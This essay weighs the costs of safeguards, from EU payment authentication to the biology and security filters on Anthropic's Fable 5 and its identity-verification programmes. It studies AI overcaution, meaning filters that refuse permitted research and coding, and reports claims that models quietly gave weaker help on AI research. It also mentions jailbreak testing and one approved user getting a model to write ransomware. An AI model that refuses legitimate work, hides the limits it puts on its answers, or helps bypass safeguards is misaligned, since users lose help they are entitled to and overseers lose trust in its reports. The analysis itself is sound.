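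An AI company could likewise ask for identity documents only when a request or account looked risky. But payment providers find out how well their risk scores work, because cardholders dispute payments they did not make and regulators collect the totals. An AI company that helps someone plan an attack may never learn that it did, so it would struggle to show that its misuse rate was low enough to justify an exemption.

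### Who pays for the remaining fraud

Liability rules determine who is first charged for a fraudulent payment and affect how often shoppers have to authenticate. If a payment provider uses an exemption from authentication, it becomes liable for unauthorised transactions. It can pass that risk to the shop by contract, and Forter warns shops that using more exemptions will expose them to more fraud and chargebacks (payments that the card issuer takes back from the shop). If the shopper authenticates, card-network rules usually put the loss on the bank that issued the card. A shop therefore has to choose between losing some customers at checkout and paying for some fraud.

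Customers may still bear the loss, especially if someone tricked them into authenticating a payment. The table shows how much of the recorded losses in 2024 fell on payment service users, including businesses.

| Type of payment | Share of fraud losses borne by users |
| --- | --- |
| Bank transfers | 85% |
| Cash withdrawals | 53% |
| Direct debits (the user here is the payee) | 53% |
| Cards | 38% |
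| Electronic money | 26% |

Users bore about €2.5 billion of the €3.8 billion. The EBA and ECB suggest that some countries treat every authenticated transfer as one the customer authorised, which would leave a tricked customer without a refund. If so, the check protects the bank by preventing some fraud and by providing evidence against the customer when it fails. For card fraud, Irish providers covered more than 80% of the losses, while customers bore most of them in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania.

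The European Commission proposed two laws to revise the directive in June 2023, alongside its *Report on the review of Directive 2015/2366/EU* (2023). Under the proposal, a payment provider would generally have to refund a consumer who lost money to a fraudster posing as that provider, unless the consumer had been grossly negligent. According to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*, the reform should shift more liability to providers. Four large Dutch banks had already voluntarily agreed to refund many such victims. In 2022, Dutch consumers got back 89% of the €51 million they reported losing to impersonation fraud.

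The main argument for this change is that a bank can notice suspicious patterns across thousands of accounts, while a customer sees only one phone call. Making the bank pay gives it a reason to look for those patterns. A similar argument arises over liability for AI developers. But honest bank customers may still bear some of the burden, through higher fees or through delays and questions when they make an unusual transfer.

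### Does the effort cost more than the fraud?

Herley weighs the small burden that security advice places on everyone against the larger losses of a few. In his example, the average user has a 1% chance each year of losing ten hours to an attack. The expected loss is six minutes a year, so a precaution is worth only about one second of the user's time a day.

Cologgi's figures allow a rough version of this test for authentication. Italy saved about €60 million over two and a half years, during which customers authenticated about €40 billion of remote payments. That is €1.50 per €1,000, or 7.5 cents on a €50 purchase, roughly the average card payment in the study. If the check takes 30 seconds, it is worthwhile only for people who value their time at less than €9 an hour. CMSPI claimed that successful authentications can take a minute or more, and at one minute the limit falls to €4.50.

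Lost sales make the result worse. Suppose the check prevented 5% of these purchases, and each lost purchase would have been worth 10% of its price to the buyer and the shop combined. The loss would be about €5 for every €1,000, more than three times the saving. Both percentages are guesses, but they show that even a small share of lost sales could outweigh the measured benefit.

One objection to Herley is that fraud may be low because people make the effort, so the effort should be compared with the fraud that would occur if they stopped. In his example, if 5% of users would become victims without the precaution, it would be worth up to five seconds a day. Cologgi's calculation allows for this only in part, because it assumes that Italian fraud rates would have stayed at their 2019 level. Thieves might have stolen much more from a country that left its online payments unprotected while its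 neighbours tightened security. The much higher fraud rate on card payments to recipients outside the EEA is consistent with this. Still, a minute of time at €15 an hour is worth 25 cents, so the check would need to prevent more than three times as much fraud as Cologgi estimated to make up for the time alone.

Cologgi also argues that safer payments make people more willing to shop online, which benefits every shop and is not included in the €60 million. Customers may also have less difficulty with the check once they get used to it. Both effects favour authentication, but there is no reliable estimate of either.

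The reply works better for a compulsory check than for the advice Herley was writing about. If most people ignore a piece of advice, it can't be the reason fraud is low. A bank could settle much of the question about authentication by waiving the check on a random sample of small payments and measuring how much fraud followed. It could refund the victims, which makes the experiment acceptable in a way that randomly switching off a filter on pathogen questions would not be.

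## Filters on biology and security questions in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with filters on some requests. If a request looks as though it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer, an older and less capable Claude model answers it instead. Users don't have to prove anything, whereas a European bank that doubts a payment can ask the customer for more proof. But people who work in biology or computer security get the weaker model for much of their work. A small group of vetted organisations got the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some of the filters lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

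### How a flagged request reaches a weaker model

Safety classifiers check every request to Fable and can cut off an answer partway through. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers review everything the model reads, including attached files, saved memory and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The main targets are cyberattack techniques and dual-use topics in biology, such as virology, toxicology and drug design. Other classifiers cover distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers, and a few specialised tasks in building large language models.

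When a classifier fires, Anthropic's apps usually send the request to a fallback model from the company's Opus line and label the answer with that model's name. At launch, the fallback was always Claude Opus 4.8. Biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while security requests still go to Opus 4.8.

After a flagged question switches a conversation to Opus, the conversation stays there until the user changes it back. Changing back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up the fallback to Opus themselves. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that without the fallback, a flagged request got an outright refusal.

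Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests. If the biology classifier blocks a request before Fable has written anything, customers who pay by usage still pay for that request, and they pay separately for the answer from Opus. Anthropic's reason is that free refusals would make it cheaper to probe the filters, and it charges only in the categories where it believes mistakes are rarest. The charges are small. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for the latest version, so a long request of 50,000 tokens would cost 40 cents.

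Fable users also give up some privacy, even if the classifiers never flag them. At launch, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, even for business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests. It has since offered some businesses ways to avoid this.

### Why Anthropic widened the safety margin

In a post on Fable's security filters, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

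| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better tell who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
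| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, though the filter catches some by mistake |

The last two rows contain most of the safety margin, the requests that Anthropic judges probably harmless but blocks anyway. A classifier can only estimate how risky a request is, so if it blocked only the requests it rated as dangerous, it would miss dangerous ones that it rated slightly too low. A lower threshold catches more of these by also blocking requests that are rated as harmless.

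Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a second reason for the margin. Attackers use unusual prompts, called jailbreaks, to get round a model's safeguards, but many of these unlock only one narrow kind of answer. If the margin is wide, a weak jailbreak may get the attacker only an answer that was harmless anyway.

Anthropic gave Fable 5's filters a larger safety margin than in any earlier launch, and in biology they blocked almost everything. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months until the classifiers were more precise.

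Compared with that delay, the wide margin did biologists little harm. They would have been using Opus 4.8 either way, and everyone else got Fable sooner. Biologists lost only the time they spent on requests that Fable wouldn't answer. A release with narrower filters would have harmed them less but exposed the public to more risk.

However, the delay argument can justify refusing patients' questions only for a couple of months, while engineers improve a classifier. In December 2026, Fable was still sending drug researchers' questions to Opus, and Anthropic says this is because the subject is dangerous.

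### What an average of under 5% hides

In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Some of the flagged users may have been malicious, so this figure is not a false positive rate. Anthropic also uses "false positive" only when a classifier fires on content it was not supposed to cover. When Fable refuses a vaccine researcher's question about virology, Anthropic counts the classifier as having worked, even though the researcher is a legitimate user.

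The average is also a poor guide to how the filters affect any particular group. CovertSwarm, a British security firm, remarks in *Claude Fable 5* that most office workers would barely notice the 5%, but that it covers the whole job of someone in security.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The invented figures below are consistent with both that reduction and the launch average, assuming that no session has more than one fallback.

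| Users | Sessions | Fallbacks in June | Fallbacks after the August change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug researchers | 400 | 380 (95%) | 380 (95%) |
| Patients, clinicians and students with biology questions | 3,000 | 2,700 (90%) | 82 (2.7%) |
| Everyone else | 96,600 | 966 (1%) | 966 (1%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 4,046 (4.0%) | 1,428 (1.4%) |

In June, the filter interrupts nearly every session in two of the three groups, yet the overall rate is only 4%. After August, biology fallbacks fall 85%, from 3,080 to 462, but drug researchers are no better off. The overall rate can also fall because people give up. If half the drug researchers had stopped using Fable in June, it would have fallen slightly, to 3.9%.

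Anthropic changed Fable's classifier in August. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and outside experts for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data written from the revised rules. Patients could then ask about their lab results and symptoms with far fewer interruptions, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work. Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

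Anthropic brought the improvement to its own apps and developer platform on 6 August, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow.

Some people lost access because their work merely resembled biology. Rob Patro maintains a widely used genomics program that measures gene activity from RNA data. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes writing detailed instructions for Fable to help translate the program into another programming language. The filter rejected them immediately and offered to send them to Opus 4.8. Translating code poses no obvious biological risk, so the filter was probably reacting to the program's subject.

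### The loss is the gap between two models

A person whose question falls back still gets an answer. The total loss to legitimate users is therefore roughly

loss = n × (F − O + c),

where n is the number of their requests that the filter blocks, F is the average value of the answers Fable would have given, O is the average value of the answers Opus gives, and c is the cost of the interruption. When no fallback is set up, O is zero until the user finds help somewhere else.

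For simple questions, F and O are nearly equal. Shortly after the launch, the technology site The Verge asked Fable some basic questions. IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese summary of the test, reports that Fable would not describe a cell membrane or explain mitochondria, hay fever or how asthma drugs work. Opus 4.8 gave a full answer almost every time. These refusals made the filter look absurd, but each probably did very little harm.

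The gap is wider in research. Before the launch, Anthropic's scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model had written them, and preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. Fable and Mythos are the same model apart from their filters, so this gives some idea of what a biologist loses when Fable passes a question to an Opus model.

Later safety tests allow a rough estimate of the working time researchers lose to the filters. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's tests of the version released in November, in which teams spent up to 16 hours on difficult scientific tasks with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. On those figures, the better model saved an extra 6.6 working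 days per project. If a student loses one minute when Fable won't explain mitochondria, about 3,200 students together lose as much time as one research team. This probably understates the gap, because the researcher actually falls back to the older Opus 5.

The gap between biology and other fields may also grow. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back to another model, because Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable of the long research projects that most worry the company. Opus 5.5 is more capable and therefore has filters like Fable's. A drug researcher without special access stays on Opus 5 for dual-use questions while colleagues in other fields move to each new model.

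The filters can also lower performance on work unrelated to their targets. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, the company's own results put it 5.1 percentage points behind the less restricted Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that a footnote attributed the difference to security filters firing on tasks that did not involve security. On a related test of scientific computing, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of work.

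Anthropic bears part of the cost itself. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards, and it risks losing customers who find the safeguards annoying. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to fix mistakes that affect many people. That reason is weaker when the mistakes affect few people, or when those people leave without complaining. If the filter slows the development of a drug, future patients also bear some of the burden, and they can't respond by switching to a competitor.

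### The filters in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Users complained about the filters from the start. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that they were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, adds that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. In July, after a government order had briefly taken the model offline, Anthropic added a stricter security classifier that it knew would flag more harmless coding and debugging.

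Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented the September version partly as a response to such feedback. Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer security interventions per session. It also reported 85% fewer interventions for biology and medicine, which is probably the August improvement rather than a second 85% cut.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November with the same basic arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one model, with strong biology and security filters on Fable, the version everyone can use. Anthropic still advises against using Fable for professional biology research and warns users to expect frequent fallbacks even in routine security work.

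Most of these blocks are visible to users. But Silicon Canals reported that, at launch, Fable gave some people developing advanced language models worse help without switching models or telling them. Anthropic's current rules list such work among the topics that are meant to produce a visible fallback. In November, however, the engineer Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models sabotaged machine-learning research "at every stage". According to Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company did not degrade answers about AI research when users asked for them, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's skills in that area during training.

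One engineer's complaint is weak evidence of sabotage, but it does show a problem with hidden limits, because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model made an ordinary mistake or its developer deliberately limited it. A fallback notice lets the user rephrase the question, report the error or try another company's model. Without that notice, the user may waste days on a bad answer, and the developer receives no report to count.

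### Blocks at Google, and who else a filter might treat worse

Google faced similar complaints about its Gemini app after an update in late August 2026. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an anonymous blog post from The AI Downside, collects reports from users who could no longer get help with fiction that mentioned blood. One user said the app treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's average rating in Google's store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

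We can't tell from these reports how often Gemini refuses harmless requests, because people rarely post about a chatbot that answered them, and the update may have annoyed reviewers in other ways. But the reports illustrate why counting blocks is a poor way to compare developers. Some Gemini users said that a block had deleted their entire conversation. That would make the interruption cost c in the formula above very large, so such a filter could harm its users more than one that blocks several times as often but passes each question to another model.

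Fable's filters also make outside testing harder. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch to Opus appeared in a separate log rather than the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Anyone choosing a model by its published scores needs to know whether those scores include answers from Opus.

Fable's classifiers look for particular subjects, so how often they fire depends heavily on a user's occupation. Filters can also respond to how people write or describe themselves, as Google's Perspective API did. An overall average would hide these differences, just as it hides the one between drug researchers and everyone else. A developer could test for them by writing the same harmless questions in several languages and dialects, and with different stated identities, then comparing how often the filter fires.

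Two people could also get different treatment for the same words because of their accounts. Anthropic is starting to use "account trust signals" on Opus 5 and 5.5 to reduce false positives. This could help many established customers, but new customers would have had no chance to earn that trust.

### The case for the filters

Anthropic's main argument is that a single successful misuse could be catastrophic. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities unavailable elsewhere. In one test, the underlying model outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without being trained for the task. Gene therapy uses such viruses to deliver treatments, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. Shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting, so the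 result is a warning sign but far from showing that the model could design a weapon.

The November exercise also points to a real but limited danger. Thirteen of the 16 participants working on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new or important an idea was. A skilled group might be able to correct those errors. US intelligence agencies believe that several governments probably still run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which would have the staff to do so.

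There is reasonable evidence that the filters are hard to defeat. Before launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a range of harmful answers, and found none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. In Anthropic's security tests, the filters prevented Fable from making any progress on attack tasks, but those tests did not include attempts to evade the filters.

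Anthropic has also cited users' complaints as a sign that its safeguards are strong. Complaints show that a filter blocks a lot, but one that blocked requests at random would produce complaints too. The jailbreak tests are much better evidence, but neither they nor the complaints show how many attackers the filters have stopped.

When a question is dual-use, a fallback withholds the same help from researchers as from attackers. If Opus were nearly as good as Fable at designing viruses, the filter would do little to hinder virologists or to protect the public. The filter might also delay a weapons programme by the six or seven working days that a research team loses. Filtering these questions therefore makes sense only if the harm from helping the rare attacker outweighs the benefit of helping many more researchers, which is plausible for an engineered pandemic.

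That reasoning is harder to apply to the safety margin. Most questions about asthma drugs would be useless to an attacker, so blocking them protects the public only when a dangerous request is so similar that the classifier can't tell them apart. In August, Anthropic checked that its retrained classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests while allowing many more harmless ones. If that holds up against determined attackers, most of the burden on patients, clinicians and students came from an imprecise classifier and was not a permanent requirement of safety. Better classifiers would help drug researchers less, because their questions are dual-use.

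## Identity and credential checks for security and biology work

The wording of a dual-use request doesn't reveal its purpose, so Anthropic and OpenAI offer trusted access, which loosens the restrictions for users who have proved their identity and purpose. Honest users who pass these checks regain some of the access the filters blocked, but they have to provide documents, wait and give up some privacy. The filters still restrict honest users who can't pass.

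### The argument for checking the person

Wybitul proposes that developers and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and attach a check to each. In biology, anyone could ask for basic facts, a protocol for the gene-editing tool CRISPR would require an identity check, and a question about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. If a user asked without the certificate, the system would tell them which check to complete. The checks would also make it harder to split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, because those questions would need credentials too.

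Attackers can pass CAPTCHAs and some other tests as easily as honest people can. An identity check puts a greater burden on attackers. Everyone has to show a passport, but an attacker also leaves a record that could help the police. This advantage disappears if the attacker uses a stolen identity or takes over an approved account.

Wybitul argues that if developers offer the check only for requests they would otherwise refuse, no legitimate user is worse off, because anyone who dislikes the check can ignore it. That is true as long as the filter stays the same, but a developer with a verification programme may feel free to block more, since professionals can apply for an exemption. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its general models as conservative and says they "block most cyber work". It is hard to know how much they would block without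 the programme.

Requiring a check for questions that models now answer freely would burden honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Like the average for Fable's filters, that figure doesn't show how heavily the burden falls on biologists. But they would need to pass the check only once, so counting the people who would have to prove their identity, and those who couldn't, would be more useful than counting queries.

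### Anthropic's rules for security work

Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with a single level of access. On 6 October it merged the programme with Project Glasswing, through which it had given its Mythos model to organisations that secure critical software. The merged programme had three tiers of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules as they stood in early December.

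| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
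| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An individual applicant needs a paid plan, a physical government photo ID and a phone that can take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both have to describe their security work. For Defense Access, an organisation also has to confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December it will have to stop using long-lived keys. These rules presumably exist because anyone who stole an approved customer's key would get the same access as the customer.

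Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of expertise. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or with a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent client reference or similar document. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

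Approved users must let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos. For security researchers, that data may include flaws nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic says it is working on a way for eligible organisations to store the data themselves.

Approval covers only the customer's own systems and independent bug hunting. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a second approval, which takes about another week. Since October, Anthropic has accepted applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept any product that lets customers prompt the model, so a start-up can't use the programme to sell a security chatbot.

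Applicants can't edit a submitted application, but they can reapply seven days after a refusal. Those who apply for a higher tier and qualify for a lower one get the lower one while they wait. Organisations also have to manage their access carefully. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

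Approved users still run into filters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at multistage cyber operations. Without the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and four succeeded. Much of the work in such operations belongs in a higher tier, so this isn't a false positive rate. But the test shows that the lowest tier, the only one open to individuals, leaves most of the restrictions on attack-like work in place.

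### Access at OpenAI and for biology

OpenAI's security programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, works on the same principle. What users can do depends on their verified identity, organisation, type of work and account security, according to *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026). Approved users can analyse malware and check patches, but they need a further level of access to write exploits. On 30 April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic launched its programme, OpenAI also restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders (AppSec Santa, 2026).

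Individuals have fewer options in biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, which must show that the research fits their institutional mission and have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by their own staff, and a named person to oversee access. If a customer breaks the terms and someone else is harmed as a result, the customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities and legal costs, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this. One dishonest colleague could therefore ruin a five-person laboratory, which is less able than a large drug company to buy insurance and employ compliance staff.

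OpenAI has a separate application route for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable models for biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another arrangement, for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. It acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

Anthropic doesn't loosen its biology filters for users in its cyber programme, even those in the highest tier. It is working with the US government to set up an access programme for life scientists, and says it has enrolled the first participants. It also offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists, but these don't give access to Fable for professional biology. Only a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or someone of similar rank at an academic or nonprofit institution can apply and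 then add lab members, so junior researchers depend on their supervisors to get these subscriptions.

### Who the rules shut out

People on Anthropic's free plan can't apply for cyber access. The October changes seem to have reduced access for individuals who do offensive work. Before then, the application portal listed penetration testing (authorised break-in tests) and simulated attacks among the uses open to individual applicants. Both now require Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. A freelance tester who registers a business might qualify through a CVE credit in the firm's name. Without that or another recognised proof, the firm would need a second certified tester and a year of trading.

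The rules are less clear for young researchers. Pogorelec reports that individual researchers may qualify for Defense Access if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities. In its December instructions, Anthropic asks individuals only for identification and a description of their work, but advises them to link to evidence that reviewers can check independently, because a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. If reviewers expect a public record, beginners will have to look for their first vulnerability with weaker tools than established competitors have.

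An applicant's country and customers can matter too. In an October version of its rules, Anthropic said it considered an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organisation to share its access. It was also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria may be sensible, but an honest firm can't do much about the government it operates under.

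Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out expired documents, digital IDs and temporary paper ones. Someone waiting for a replacement driving licence may have no acceptable ID. In biology, Wybitul suggests temporary manual approval for researchers whose countries don't issue the required certificate. This would allow someone to judge the person instead of the paperwork, as a manual override would have done in Jharkhand's ration shops, which lacked one.

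### What applicants report

There was only one level of access until October 2026, and most published accounts date from before then. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes an application made in April, after Claude's programming tool refused to discuss new settings in Git, a system for tracking changes to code. Anthropic approved the application within a few days. The researcher at AppSec Santa was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon.

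Van de Meer (2026) gives the most detailed account in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*. He applied for access in September, after the filter had stopped a session in which he had no offensive purpose and interrupted him several times while he was tracking down a software crash. He showed a government ID, filled in a form about his work and gave his blog and public profiles as evidence. He got access, and he supports the restriction because he regards much security knowledge as dual-use.

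These applicants found the process quick, but their experiences may not be typical. All three could explain their work convincingly, and van de Meer had years of public writing to point to. People who were refused or gave up are probably less likely to write about the process. Anthropic's instructions give target times but no approval figures.

The April account also casts doubt on how much protection the check provided. After being approved, its author got Claude Opus 4.7 to write ransomware, which the programme was supposed to block for everyone. If an approved user could do that easily, a criminal with a plausible identity could have too. Anthropic has since changed its models and rules, so this may no longer work.

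In July, vetted users complained that the models were inconsistent. Antipov, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, says the same request could get a detailed answer on one day and a refusal on another. Specialists spent time rewording requests and justifying their work to the system. An employee of a smartphone parts manufacturer outside the trusted programmes said the model stopped as soon as it detected a security task. Other researchers didn't mind the filters much, because they used AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code.

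As of December, Anthropic still warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks. The target time for Defense Access has fallen since October from seven business days to two days, but a target doesn't show how long applicants actually wait.

### How often identity checks reject the right person

The best measurements of identity checks come from a test of five commercial products by the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for the federal government. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people used their own phones to photograph an ID document and take a selfie for each product. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) analysed the results in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*. They removed fraudulent attempts, so every rejection in their results was a mistake, and they identified the products only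 by animal names.

| Product | Genuine users rejected | Groups outside the expected range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian American and Pacific Islander users, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Black users and users with darker skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

The researchers repeatedly resampled the participants to measure how much rejection rates varied between groups by chance. A product counted as equitable if every group stayed within the resulting margin. For Dingo, the margin was 5.5 percentage points either side of the average, or 10.3% to 21.3%, so it could have passed with a rejection rate of 11% for one group and 21% for another. The results for Marmot and Badger therefore don't rule out fairly large differences between groups. The darkest skin-tone category had only 576 people, and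 its rejection rate was close to the upper limit for three other products.

In actual use, fewer people would fail permanently, because they could try again. The study didn't tell participants whether they had passed, so they had no reason to take a better photo. About 1.1% of genuine users would fail twice in a row (10.5% of 10.5%) if Marmot's mistakes were independent, and 10.5% would if the mistakes all came from lasting problems, such as a damaged card or a poor camera. The real figure is probably between the two. On the other hand, the study left out people who gave up before trying all five products, and they may have found the technology harder to use.

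Poorer users may fail identity checks more often. GSA planned to study whether people with newer or more expensive phones had fewer false rejections. *The Folly of AI for Age Verification* (McIlroy-Young, 2025) argues that camera-based age checks will cause more trouble for people who can't afford good cameras and lighting. This is a prediction based on similar systems, and age checks have to estimate what an ID document states, but both kinds of check depend on photo quality.

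None of this gives an error rate for Anthropic's own check, which the company Persona runs. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) lists six companies that the GSA named in its plans for the study, and Persona isn't among them. The gap between 10.5% and 53.1% shows how much error rates can vary between suppliers. An AI company that requires these checks could publish how many people fail at the first attempt, how many eventually pass and how many stop trying.

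Anthropic allows several attempts at the identity check and offers a help form to people who still fail. Persona holds the photos, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

A mistaken check can also lock someone out of more than the AI tool, including any email, photos and work documents kept in the same account. On 28 November 2026, a developer complained that Google had locked his entire account when he tried to verify his identity for Antigravity, its AI programming tool. *Google обещает больше не путать программистов с роботами* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Google admitted the mistake and blamed an automated system that looks for hijacked accounts. Google restored the account in less than a day and promised to let more people unlock their accounts by text message. But the complaint had drawn more than four million views, and many owners of wrongly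 locked accounts can't attract that much attention.

### A developer blocked on his own product

Anthropic responds to complaints about verification by saying that everyday secure development doesn't require it. Anyone can use its general models to review code, patch known issues and sort through security alerts. In October, its list of permitted uses also included finding vulnerabilities in a user's own source code.

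On 19 November, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) described a case that should have fallen within those limits. A senior engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. Claude found a flaw with a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. He objected to handing over his passport, giving up any exemption from data retention and waiting several days for a possible refusal. He switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. It confirmed the flaw, helped him fix it and checked that the fix worked.

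Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, notes that this is one person's experience and that the engineer didn't name the Claude model. But the post got more than 500 points on the technology forum Hacker News, which suggests that the complaint was familiar. Cornelißen also notes that Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allows security research on systems you own or operate. The engineer had broken no rule, and the filter could not verify that the product was his.

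The engineer didn't publish his prompts, so we can't tell which step triggered the filter. If it was the search or the one-line fix, the filter blocked work that Anthropic says is open to everyone. Anthropic acknowledged in the notice van de Meer saw in September that Opus 5.5's safeguards could flag work unrelated to security, and it said in its October announcement that it was still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding.

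The filter may instead have reacted to an attempt to prove that the flaw was real. Confirming vulnerabilities falls under Defense Access, so the filter would then have applied Anthropic's rules correctly. But engineers who find a possible flaw usually want to know whether an attacker could use it and whether their patch would stop the attack. He also said he wanted to check whether published attack code could be adapted against his services. Under the current rules, he could write a patch without showing his passport but might need to show it to test the patch.

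It's also unclear whether he would have qualified. Defense Access is for security teams, other employees who regularly do security work, and individuals such as independent researchers. His employer could have applied and extended its access to developers, but few companies would do that for one small fix. Applying is worth the effort for a professional tester who would use the access all year, but an engineer who runs into the filter a few times a year will probably give up or use something else.

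### Unfixed flaws and open-weight models

If the engineer had given up, his product's users would have remained exposed without knowing a filter was involved. There is no good count of how many flaws stay unfixed for this reason. The loss may be small where people can easily find another tool, as he did.

The harm a filter does also depends on which stage of the work it interrupts. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that vulnerabilities were easier to find than ever, but that its partners' work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that experts see fixing flaws as the main bottleneck. A filter that leads to fewer flaws being found might therefore do little harm for a while, since maintainers already have a backlog. Blocking the tests that show which flaws are dangerous would be worse, because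 maintainers need that information to decide what to fix first. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told TechCrunch that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Some apparent flaws turn out to be unreachable or to matter only in rare configurations.

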